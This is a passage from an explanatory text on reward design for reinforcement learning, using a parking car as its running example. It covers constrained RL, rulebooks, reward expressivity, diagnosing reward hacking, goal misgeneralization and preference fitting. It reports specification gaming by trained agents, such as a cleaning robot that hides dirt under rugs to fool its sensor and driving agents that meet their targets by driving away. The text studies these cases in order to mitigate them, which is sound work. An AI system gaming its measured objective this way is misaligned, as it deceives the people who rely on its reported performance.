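| 1 | 0 | 8.00 | 6.00 | hastily | +0.25 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.25 | 5.95 | hastily | +0.25 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 6.50 | 5.90 | hastily | +0.25 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5.75 | 5.85 | carefully | −0.03 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 5.84 | 5.86 | carefully | −0.03 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 5.93 | 5.86 | hastily | +0.25 | +2.5 |
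| 7 | 9.4 | 5.18 | 5.81 | carefully | −0.03 | −0.3 |

Nobody had to guess the penalty. It rose until the hasty maneuver stopped paying, at about 7.1 points per contact.

The multiplier then overshot and fell back, and the car's behavior switched with it. Real policies change more gradually, but this oscillation is a familiar problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the multiplier lagging behind quick changes in the policy's behavior. One remedy, borrowed from control engineering, is to make the update also respond to the current excess and to how fast the excess is changing, which dampens the swings.

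In the table, each change in λ is 10 times the excess in that round, so the excesses of all rounds add up to a tenth of the final λ. If λ stays bounded, the average excess therefore shrinks toward zero as training goes on. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a result of this kind for noisy measurements. But the guarantee applies only to the average over training. In the long run, the car in the example still parks hastily in about one round in nine, and if training stops after round 6, the finished car touches the curb in 30% of episodes.

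### What a limit allows

A limit of 0.05 contacts per episode permits contact in one episode out of 20, regardless of which episodes those are. If 5% of the bays in a lot are very narrow, a car that scrapes a tire every time it parks in those bays and never anywhere else meets the limit. A car that spreads the same number of scrapes evenly over the lot also meets it. A driver whose own bay is narrow would get a scrape every time with the first car, but only about one time in 20 with the second.

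Wachi and colleagues list other versions. One limits the probability that an episode includes any contact. This probability can't exceed the expected number of contacts, so limiting the expected number to 0.05 also keeps the probability at or below 5%. The strictest versions require the car to stay within the limit at every step with probability 1.

Discounting can loosen the limit. Many algorithms discount costs the same way they discount rewards, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a contact at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a contact. If all contacts happen around that step, which is plausible because the car reaches the curb at the end of the maneuver, a limit of 0.05 permits contact in about 14% of episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to tighten the limit to compensate, though this makes the policy more cautious.

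Setting $d$ to 0 seems to express "without" exactly, since the number of contacts can't be negative and can average zero only if there are none. But it causes trouble when the car can't meet the limit. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to heat a simulated house with little energy while keeping the temperature inside a comfort band. They allowed no violations, but some were unavoidable because some episodes started outside the band and the house had no cooling. The multiplier climbed to its maximum allowed value of 100, and the controllers then behaved much as they would have with a large fixed penalty.

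A limit also applies only to what the designer measures. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, Max Brodeur describes a summer project at the game company Ubisoft, where one reward function for a driving agent had reached almost 400 lines of code. Instead of setting the weights by hand, his group set target percentages, such as the share of time a car may spend off its path, and a program adjusted the weights. After a few hours of training, the cars met every target by turning around and driving away from their destination at the right speed. The path constraint measured only how far a car was to the left or right of the path. Brodeur added a constraint for moving forward along the path, and the cars then drove as intended.

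### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

In October 2026, Osei's *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* tested a penalty for forbidden shortcuts. The simulated robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one a disposal bin. It can vacuum up one patch of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering a patch raises the score as much as removing it. The true objective is the number of patches that reach the bin.

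Osei first trained an agent for 500 episodes of 40 steps with the sensor's score as the reward, adding potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. The trained policy covered two patches and delivered no dirt. For another agent, Osei defined a penalty of 1 for each covered patch and 1 for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. Osei subtracted twice this penalty from the reward, so covering a patch now earned 1 − 2 = −1 points.

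| | Sensor score only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

The sensor scores are identical, so someone who looked only at them would see no difference between the two robots.

Osei calls the method constrained reinforcement learning, but the multiplier stayed at 2 throughout. In the terms used here, the experiment tests a fixed penalty per contact and doesn't show whether an adjustable multiplier would reach the right value. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The penalty explains well why the covering stopped, but the deliveries may be due as much to the demonstrations as to the penalty. The experiment used only one layout.

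The more general part is an accounting identity. Any patch that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot, so the gain in the sensor's score equals deliveries plus cost. Osei checked this on both agents and reports 2 = 0 + 2 for the first and 3 = 2 + 1 for the second. Since the second robot covered nothing, its remaining cost of 1 must be a patch that it picked up and never delivered, although the paper describes the final policy as free of this behavior. The first robot's figures don't quite fit either, because a rise in the sensor score from 20 to 23 means that three patches disappeared, not two.

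If the program also stopped the robot from exceeding a cost of $K$, deliveries could not fall more than $K$ short of the sensor's gain in any episode. That guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the average, but Osei left testing it to future work. The guarantee also requires a cost that covers every shortcut. For the car, a cost that counts tires crossing the curb line would miss a bumper sweeping over the sidewalk.

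### Penalties that act before contact

A penalty on contact comes too late to show the car which earlier action was the mistake. *REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, May 2026), a parking system that steers from camera images, adds two reward terms that respond sooner.

The predictive term is a penalty based on the path that the car would follow over the next half second. It grows with the share of this path that would be in collision. At 1 meter per second, the path is 50 centimeters long. The share is 20% if the car would hit something after 40 centimeters and 80% if it would do so after 10 centimeters, whereas a fixed penalty would be the same in both cases.

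The soft term penalizes getting close even if the car hits nothing. Let $D$ be the smallest distance between the car and any obstacle. The system converts it to a clearance value

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{\min(D,\ 1\text{ m})}{1\text{ m}}}$$

which is 1 at a distance of a meter or more and 0 at contact. The reward for an action is the lowest $T$ along its path minus the $T$ at its start. Moving from 50 to 25 centimeters away gives 0.5 − 0.71 = −0.21. Moving away gives 0, because the path includes its own starting point and the lowest value is therefore the one at the start. The term can only subtract points, and a car that backs out to straighten up pays again when it goes back in. A potential would have returned the points on the way out.

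Li and colleagues' tests included a mechanical parking bay 2.1 meters wide, which leaves the 1.9-meter-wide car about 10 centimeters on each side. Entering this bay lowers the clearance value from 1 to at most 0.32, so even a perfect driver loses 0.68 points times the weight of the term, just as a careless driver could in a wider bay. If parking earned 10 points and the weight were 15, the car would score higher by staying outside.

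Colliding too often was a larger problem for the trained car than avoiding the bay, which it doesn't seem to have learned to do. In simulation, it parked in 70% of attempts, collided in 28.5% and ran out of time in only 1.5%. On a real car, 11 of 20 attempts succeeded, 5 ended in a collision and 4 ran out of time.

In standard bays, the system collided in 11.5% of simulated attempts, compared with 16.5% without the soft term and 15% without the predictive term. With 200 attempts per version, these differences could be due to chance. Successful parking rose from 73.5% to 83.5% with the soft term, which is better evidence that it helps. Li and colleagues note that the terms give no formal guarantee of safety.

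### A strict order

Under a strict order, the car compares two behaviors by contacts first and considers parking only if the contacts are equal. In the example, careful parking causes 0.02 contacts per episode and declining the bay causes none, so the car declines. Making the parking reward ten times larger wouldn't change that, and neither would reducing the contact rate to one in a million. Since steering and sensors always have some error, a learning car that followed this order exactly would never park.

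The designer can relax the order by treating all contact rates below, say, one in 1,000 as equal, but this reintroduces a limit on the contact rate. The car also still has to measure such low rates, and distinguishing one contact in 1,000 episodes from one in 2,000 takes tens of thousands of test episodes.

A strict order works better for a planner that compares individual paths on a map. It can discard every path that crosses the curb and choose the shortest of the rest. Li and colleagues tested such a planner, Hybrid A*, giving it a finished map, while REAP worked from camera images. The planner never collided, but it parked in 67.5% of attempts in standard bays, against REAP's 83.5%. Per 100 attempts, REAP parked successfully 16 more times but collided 11.5 times. Its result is better only if a collision is less than 1.4 times as bad as a successful park is good.

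*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method behind nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a path violates it, and a rulebook ranks the rules in strict order of priority. In one test, the car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When keeping clear of obstacles ranked above staying in the lane, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With the two rules swapped, it stayed in its lane and passed closer.

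A rulebook forbids no path outright, so if every available path breaks some rule, the car takes the least bad one. Most people would want a car to mount the curb if that were the only way to avoid hitting a child. A rulebook for parking could rank injuries first, curb contact second, the painted lines third and time last. Censi and colleagues also advise measuring how badly a rule is broken. A rule that records only whether a tire touched the curb gives the car no reason to touch it gently when contact is unavoidable.

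Designers don't have to put all the rules in a fixed order. They can leave two rules unranked or combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum. Deciding the order is still hard. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts from an expert's ranking and swaps pairs of rule groups whenever a swap brings the rulebook closer to people's judgments.

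### When the reward needs a memory

A penalty per contact requires no memory, because the simulator can subtract it when the contact happens. But suppose the designer wants parking to earn nothing after any scrape. Two cars stop in the same bay in the same pose. One scraped a tire on the way in and should get 0 points, while the other should get 10. A reward function that depends only on the current step has to give both cars the same reward.

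The simplest remedy is to add a flag to the state that switches from 0 to 1 at the first contact and stays there. The reward for parking is then 10 if the flag is 0 and nothing otherwise. The agent needs to observe the flag too, since it changes which action is best. But once the flag is 1, further contact doesn't reduce the reward, so the agent has no reason to avoid scraping the curb again. A designer who wants to discourage further scrapes has to keep the penalty per contact as well.

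Ending the episode when the car touches the curb also prevents it from earning a reward for parking later, without needing a flag. But the reward then leaves out everything else that happens after contact, including the time the car takes to get out of the way.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues examined the limits of memoryless rewards more generally in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They used "Markov reward" to mean a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

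One of their examples translates easily to parking. Suppose a demonstration car visits bay A and then bay B. To show off both maneuvers, it should drive nose first into one bay and back into the other, in either order. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the rewards for nosing and backing into bay A, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ those for bay B. Both acceptable plans must earn more than both unacceptable ones. But the acceptable plans earn

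$$(a_1 + b_2) + (a_2 + b_1)$$

between them, and the unacceptable plans, $(a_1 + b_1)$ and $(a_2 + b_2)$, add up to the same four numbers. The acceptable plans can't both be better. If the state at bay B records how the car parked in bay A, the problem disappears.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues randomly drew sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward function could express some of the sets. They gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and reports failure otherwise, but it requires a finite number of states and exact knowledge of the environment. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments while no single reward function expresses it in both. A parking designer may therefore find a reward function that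 works in one lot but none that works in every lot.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton formulated the reward hypothesis, the claim that a sum of numbers can express any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

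| Condition | What it requires | In the parking lot |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent | The designer can rank a scraped tire against a frightened pedestrian |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't run in a circle | If parking slowly beats parking with a scrape, and that beats staying out, parking slowly beats staying out |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | If careful parking is better, it remains better when the bay may turn out to be closed |
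| Continuity | If one outcome is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one | There is a break-even risk of scraping |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories scales the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | An early scrape can make later differences matter less but can't reverse them |

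The first four conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced. On their own, they guarantee a suitable reward, but it may depend on the entire history. The fifth condition removes the need for memory.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it seems. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject the idea that some goods can't be compared.

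A limit on average contacts can violate independence. In the example with a limit of 0.05, careful parking is acceptable and hasty parking is not. Now suppose the bay is closed on 90% of trips, and on those trips the car goes home with no points and no contacts. Hasty parking now averages 0.03 contacts per trip, which is within the limit, and returns 0.8 points against 0.6 for careful parking. The car should therefore park hastily whenever the bay is open. The closed days lower the average enough to permit scraping on the open ones, which the designer did not intend. Counting contacts per attempt instead of per trip would prevent this.

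A strict order violates continuity. A clean park is the best outcome, staying out is the middle one and a scrape is the worst. With the penalties from earlier sections, trying and staying out were equally good when the car's chance of success was five sixths. Under a strict order, no such number exists, because trying is worse than staying out at every chance of success below 100% and better at exactly 100%. No finite penalty can reproduce this jump. Even if the penalty for a scrape is a million points and the reward for parking is 10, the car should try once the risk of a scrape is below about one in 100,000. The mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity condition in 1953, which leads to a list of numbers compared in order, much as in a rulebook.

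In practice, a penalty and a strict order may differ little. Among the three behaviors in the example, any penalty above 300 leads the car to decline the bay, as a strict order would. A large enough penalty always exists when the car has finitely many behaviors to choose from. Liebeskind and colleagues similarly found that heating controllers with a large weight on comfort came close to those with a hard constraint, but at large weights the energy needed to avoid each further unit of discomfort grew by about two orders of magnitude.

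## Finding the fault when the trained car misbehaves

Even if a reward function passes every check on paper, the trained car may stop a meter short of the bay and stay there. Changing the reward weights helps only if the reward function caused the behavior. Otherwise, the designer may damage a sound reward function without fixing the fault.

### Comparing two runs

Knox and colleagues suggest a test that needs no retraining. The designer takes the bad run, changes it just enough to remove the bad behavior, and calculates the return of both versions. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. The change has to be small because taking a different route as well would also affect the return.

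Reward hacking is also called specification gaming. Knox and colleagues consider both names unfair to an agent that has correctly maximized a flawed formula. DeepMind (2020) likewise attributes such behavior to a mis-specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

Suppose the car stops a meter short after 20 seconds and waits there until the 60-second time limit. In the altered version, it drives the same way for 20 seconds, then covers the last meter in 2 seconds and parks.

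| Reward function | Stops short and waits | Drives the last meter and parks | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for parking, −0.1 per second | −6 | 7.8 | Learning method or training situations |
| The same, plus 0.5 per second within 2 m of the target | 14 | 8.8 | Reward function |

With the second reward function, more training would only make the car wait more reliably. With the first, the designer should keep the formula unchanged and test the car in the lots where it trained. If it parks properly there, the training situations probably left something out. If it stops short there too, the learning method is more likely at fault.

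The car may also be unable to produce the altered run reliably. If a scrape loses 50 points and ends the episode, a clean finish under the first reward function still returns 7.8. But a car that scrapes a tire in 30% of its attempts at the last meter averages −10.2 if it tries and −6 if it stops short and waits, so stopping short is the better choice. This car needs practice in steering, perhaps from easier starting positions.

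### A car that wouldn't stop and a car that parked crooked

*ParkRL*, a student project by Cui, Lin and colleagues (2025), offers two real cases. The project trained a simulated car in a new random parking lot every episode. The car received up to 100 points for standing still in its bay, depending on its overlap with the bay, its distance from the center and its angle. It lost half a point per second and 1 point for each change between forward and reverse.

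When the group trained the car on the full task from the start, it reached the bay and then rolled back and forth indefinitely. It lost points at every change of direction and would have earned up to 100 by standing still for one second, so the reward function was not at fault. The car never found this large reward because a car choosing actions at random almost never stays below 0.1 meters per second for ten steps in a row. The group then began with a required stop of only 0.2 seconds, a top speed of 1 meter per second and emptier lots, and made the task harder in stages. The final car succeeded in 96.2% of episodes.

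The cause is less clear in the other case. With an earlier version of the success reward, in which the scores for distance and angle fell linearly with the error, the car learned to park 30 to 45 degrees crooked, which earned about 50 points. Straightening up could have earned nearly twice as much, so the undiscounted comparison suggests that the learning method was at fault. But training used γ = 0.99 at ten steps per second, so 95 points that arrive 6.4 seconds later are worth only 50 now. The discount factor could also be at fault, because staying crooked has the higher discounted return if straightening up takes more than 6.4 seconds.

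Cui and colleagues fixed the problem by making the scores fall exponentially, as $e^{-kx}$ for an error of $x$, and average rewards rose to about 80. They attribute the improvement to penalizing moderate errors more harshly. But for the same constant $k$, $e^{-kx}$ is never lower than the linear score $1-kx$. With their constant for the angle, a linear score would have given nothing to a car more than 36 degrees crooked. The linear version probably had a gentler slope, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the curve's shape and how much from its steepness.

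### Tuning a parking reward by machine

Özkaya and Gauger used a search program to find the weights for their parallel-parking task. The gap between the two parked cars is 310 pixels long and the agent's car is 200, so there is more room than in ISO's test space. An episode lasts at most 500 steps. In training, about half the episodes start on the road, 40% at the edge of the parking space and 10% inside it, while every test episode starts on the road.

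The reward has eight terms. "Coverage" in the table is the share of the car's area that lies inside the parking lane.

| Term | What the car receives | Range searched for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A fixed penalty per step | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Change of drive state | A penalty for switching between forward, reverse and standing | 0 to 5 |
| Standing in the lane | Coverage, at every step | 0 to 1 |
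| Entering the lane | The change in coverage since the last step | 0 to 5 |
| Distance | A penalty of the distance to the target divided by 800 | 0 to 2 |
| Heading | A penalty of the heading error divided by 90 degrees | 0 to 3 |
| Collision | One penalty, which ends the episode | 0 to 50 |
| Success | The final score $S$ times a weight | 50 to 300 |

Two coverage cutoffs determine when some terms apply. The heading penalty applies only above the upper cutoff, because on the road it would penalize the turn the car must make to enter the space. The distance penalty applies below the lower cutoff and above the upper one. The reward function has 11 constants, including the two cutoffs and the success threshold. The search program also set three parameters of the learning algorithm: the learning rate, how quickly random actions become rarer, and how many remain at the end.

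For each candidate set of 14 values, the program trained a new agent for 10 million steps and averaged its score over 1,000 test episodes. It could try up to 500 candidates. It spread the first ones evenly over the ranges, then chose the rest using a statistical model of the results. The sampled candidates averaged 26.7 points out of 100 (the paper also gives 34.4), and the best scored 95.6.

This shows that the weights matter a great deal, but it compares an average result with the best one. The best of the first random settings would have been a fairer baseline for judging the search. Özkaya and Gauger also conclude that the reward and the learning algorithm have to be tuned together, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they never tuned either one alone.

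### Where the two failures came from

In one of two typical failures, cars trained with poor settings entered the parking lane and then jittered, making tiny steering movements or short moves back and forth without ever straightening up. Özkaya and Gauger blame an imbalance between the heading penalty and the reward for being in the lane.

The formulas suggest a more specific cause. The program measures coverage at 15 points on the car. With an upper cutoff of 0.9, a standing weight of 1 and a heading weight of 3, a car that is 20 degrees crooked and has 14 points in the lane receives 0.93 − 0.67 = 0.27 per step, minus a distance penalty. If it backs out until 13 points are inside, both penalties switch off and it receives 0.87. A straight car near the target would receive almost 1 per step, but to straighten and get there, the crooked car has to cross the region where the penalties apply.

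Whether parking still earns more than jittering in the lane depends on the weight of the success reward, which the paper gives as 1 in the formula but 50 to 300 in the search. For a car inside the lane with 300 steps left, ignoring the smaller penalties, staying there earns about 95 points at γ = 0.99. Straightening up in 40 steps and finishing with a score of 95 earns about 97 points at a success weight of 1, but three changes of drive state at 2 points each reduce that to 92. Jittering without such changes then has the higher return, so the reward function is at fault. At a success weight of 50, parking earns more than 3,000 points, so the fault must lie in learning. A success threshold near 99.9 could explain the failure to learn, since a car with a fixed speed would rarely land within the tolerance.

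Other cars stayed on the road or drifted away from the bay. The collision penalty was too large compared with the success reward, so the beginner stopped trying, as in the earlier curb example. With a penalty of 50, a success reward of 95 and nothing for waiting, the break-even probability of success is 50/145, or 34%. The same values are far too lenient for a skilled driver, because trying is still worthwhile even if 65% of attempts end in a collision.

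### The score takes over as the specification

The search program removes the need to guess the weights, but it will accept any weights that raise the average of $S$. If a penalty of 0 for changing direction led to slightly better final poses, the program would set the penalty to 0, because $S$ does not depend on how the car got there. Özkaya and Gauger write that the tuned car also drives more smoothly, but their results include no measurement of smoothness.

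The score also trades off collisions against precision. A car that parks perfectly in 96% of episodes and hits something in the other 4% averages 96, so the search would select it over a car that never hits anything and always scores 95. An average of 95.6 could include up to 44 collisions in 1,000 episodes.

Scores designed by experts can also have loopholes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares programs that repeatedly write a reward function, train an agent on it and revise it. In walking and crawling tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies got more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched the recordings and judged all nine unnatural. To find out whether the learning method was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple scripts by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. The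 scripts scored about as well, so the fault was in the benchmark. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Revising a reward by trial and error

More often, a person revises the reward function. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The paper examines what can go wrong in a small task called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination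 of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked them by how well the agents met the true objective over the whole of training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The correlation between rankings was 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. When 107 reward functions were ranked under each of four learning algorithms, the correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function kept agents fed for an average of 232,055 steps with one algorithm and 107 steps with another.

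A reward function adjusted until the agent behaves may therefore suit only the algorithm and settings used during the adjustment. The discount factor is a special case, because changing it also changes which behavior is best. Reward functions that lead to faster learning also rank higher, so two that are far apart in the ranking could still lead to similar behavior after longer training. Even so, a designer who copies the weights of a parking reward but uses another algorithm can't count on the same result.

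Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. Twenty-two of them tried several and made a final choice that worked in easy layouts. Of those 22, 15 had discarded a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

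For 53% of participants, the best policy under their final reward function failed the true objective in at least one layout. The main cause was that people rated how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The order looks sensible, but the agent's best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

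A rough calculation shows why. In the worst layout, the food is nine steps from the water. The agent gets there without becoming thirsty only 39% of the time, and averaged over all trips it eats for about four steps, earning about 4 points. It can then lose up to 9 points walking back thirsty. At the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps without risk. A parking reward that gives points for every step in the lane can lead to the same mistake, since being in the lane really is better than being on the road.

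### Which revisions are legitimate

Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for revising a reward after watching the agent. The designer may want to improve shaping that was defined separately from the true reward, because shaping is part of the learning method. Or the designer may have learned something about the task from the agent's behavior. If the car stops with its bumper over the sidewalk and the designer realizes that this matters, the reward should include it. Neither reason justifies permanently reducing the penalty for a scrape because the car has stopped attempting to park.

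Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one that serves as a setting of the learning algorithm. Özkaya and Gauger do roughly this with their score and their step reward. The designer can then change the second reward as often as necessary and judge every version by the first.

Testing the car in new layouts is another safeguard. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers write a reward function with particular training scenarios in mind, and it may lead to bad behavior in others. In the Hungry Thirsty study, 83% of participants had a reward function that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% had one that worked when the two were as far apart as possible. The parking equivalent would be a reward function that works in wide bays but fails in narrow ones.

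A designer can keep one group of parking lots for checking each revision and another for a single test at the end. If a failure in the final test leads to another revision, the next final test needs new lots, because the old ones have now influenced the design. Özkaya and Gauger's 1,000 test episodes vary the starting position but always use the same bay, so their score of 95.6 doesn't show how well the car would park in other bays. They also used the same kind of score to choose the winning setting. It would help to count collisions, changes of direction and cars still moving at the end, none of which the search optimized directly.

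### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Suppose every bay in training was next to a parked white van. A car that steers by camera can collect the full reward by looking for either the bay or the van. In a new lot, where the van is parked away from the bay, the car may drive up to the van and stop there. The two-run comparison shows that the reward function is not at fault, because it gives 10 points for parking in the bay and nothing for stopping beside a van. The car still parks perfectly in the old lots.

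*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but gets little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in that environment. A car that gets stuck because its camera image is upside down doesn't meet the definition.

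The same problem could occur in Özkaya and Gauger's setup, even without vans. The network receives both the car's absolute position and its offset from the bay. Since the bay never moves, a policy could rely on either and score the same. Moving the bay would show which one it uses.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that closely resembles the van example. A simulated mouse gets 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is on a dish, and in a few the two are apart. The researchers varied the share of training mazes with the two apart from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the mouse in mazes where they were always apart. With ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse reliably went for the cheese only if this share was about 1% or more. Below that, it tended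 to go to the dish. In two other tasks, the share had to be about 10%.

Ordinary training does not correct the error because the error hardly affects the average return. If 1 training bay in 200 has no van beside it, a car that only looks for vans loses at most 0.5% of the highest possible return. Training that stops within 0.5% of the optimum may therefore produce such a car.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training more often in situations where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return falls far short of the best possible one. A van-seeking car has high regret in any lot where the van is in the wrong place, so the training program would keep choosing such lots, even if the designer had never thought of vans. They prove that a policy can't have this fault in any of the available situations if its worst-case regret is close enough to the lowest achievable. In the experiments,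 the strongest version of the method produced an agent that went for the cheese even when only 1 maze in 100,000 separated the cheese from the dish. That version was given the best possible return for every maze, which a designer usually has to estimate. With estimated returns, the method did worse than ordinary training in one of the three tasks.

The remedy also needs a simulator that can produce parking lots that reveal the fault, and a reward function that is correct in those lots. Otherwise the designer has to notice the fault in tests, where the success rate alone can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on video game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin's position became random, the agent still got it in 59% of levels. But an agent that ignored the coin ran into it in 55.5% of levels, so the trained agent was probably not looking for it either.

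It is hard to predict which cue an agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It followed color, choosing the gem 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, and the agents usually followed shape more than color.

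Brown and Young trained most of their agents on two goals in succession, and preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. If a car trains first in easy lots that all have a white van beside the bay, then in harder lots where some still do, it may keep relying on the van and learn little about the painted lines.

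## Rewards drawn from people's choices or written by language models

A driver who doesn't know how many points to deduct for a change of direction can usually say which of two parking maneuvers was better. Several methods turn such judgments, or other evidence of what people want, into a reward function. With these methods, the designer writes only part of the formula or none of it, but each still needs human input, which can also misstate the goal.

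| Method | What a person supplies | What comes out | Where the goal can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Choices between pairs of runs | Weights for the reward terms | Terms missing from the formula, or runs missing from the pairs |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recordings of good driving | Reward functions that would explain the driving | The driver's habits, or situations the driver never met |
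| Inverse reward design | A written reward function and the lots its designer had in mind | A probability for each possible reward function | The list of possible reward functions |
| Reward writing by a language model | A task description, the simulator's code, and a score or judge | Reward code | The score or the judge |

### Fitting a weight to three choices

Suppose a reward function subtracts 0.1 points per second and $w$ points for each change of direction, and the designer doesn't know what $w$ should be. A person compares three pairs of runs. In each pair, one run has one fewer change of direction but takes longer. The person prefers that run when it takes 5 or 15 seconds longer, but not when it takes 30 seconds longer.

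If the person never makes mistakes, $w$ must be between 1.5 and 3. The usual method allows for mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, describe the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers run A to run B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the returns of the two runs. If the returns are equal, the choice is a coin toss. With a lead of 1 point, the person chooses the better run 73% of the time, and with a lead of 3 points, 95%. For three values of $w$, the model gives the actual answers these probabilities:

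| $w$ | Accepts 5 s | Accepts 15 s | Rejects 30 s | All three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 88% | 21% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 73% | 62% | 40% |
| 4 | 97% | 92% | 27% | 24% |

The fitted weight, which makes the answers most probable, is about 2.5. With this weight, one change of direction reduces the reward as much as 25 extra seconds.

If the person had rejected 15 extra seconds but accepted 30, the best weight would still be 2.5, because in this example it depends only on how often the person chose the smoother run. But the probability of the answers would drop from 40% to 9%, which suggests that the person may have misread a question or may care about something the formula leaves out.

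In this model, the size of the rewards also affects the predicted choices. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but it turns a lead of 1 point into a lead of 10, which makes the predicted choice almost certain. Fixing the time penalty at 0.1 therefore also fixed the rate of mistakes the model predicts. If a program fits both weights to answers that never conflict, it can always make those answers more probable by scaling both weights up, so the size of the weights must be limited.

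A reward formula fitted to people's choices can reflect only the features it has terms for. Suppose a person compares recordings of two runs with the same number of direction changes and rejects the faster one, which took 20 seconds, because the car's bumper hangs over the sidewalk. Since the formula has no term for the bumper's position, the fitting will either leave this choice as an error or make the formula reward slow parking.

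### Questions that cut away possible weights

Shi and Knox assume that the person answers without mistakes, and they choose the questions so that few are needed. Each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights. After the three answers above, a change of direction could be worth anywhere from 15 to 30 seconds, so the most useful next question is whether the person would accept 22.5 extra seconds, the midpoint, to avoid one change. Either answer halves the range, and four such questions narrow it to less than 1 second.

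With three reward terms, such as time, direction changes and crookedness, there are two exchange rates to find, and the remaining possibilities form an area. Each question divides this area with a straight line, and the answer rules out one side. The program finds a point near the middle of what is left and asks a question whose line passes through it, so that either answer rules out a large part. The number of questions grows in proportion to $n \log \kappa$, where $n$ is the number of terms and $\kappa$ rises with $n$ and with the required precision. Doubling the number of terms slightly more than doubles the number of questions, while increasing the precision tenfold adds only a fixed number of questions per term.

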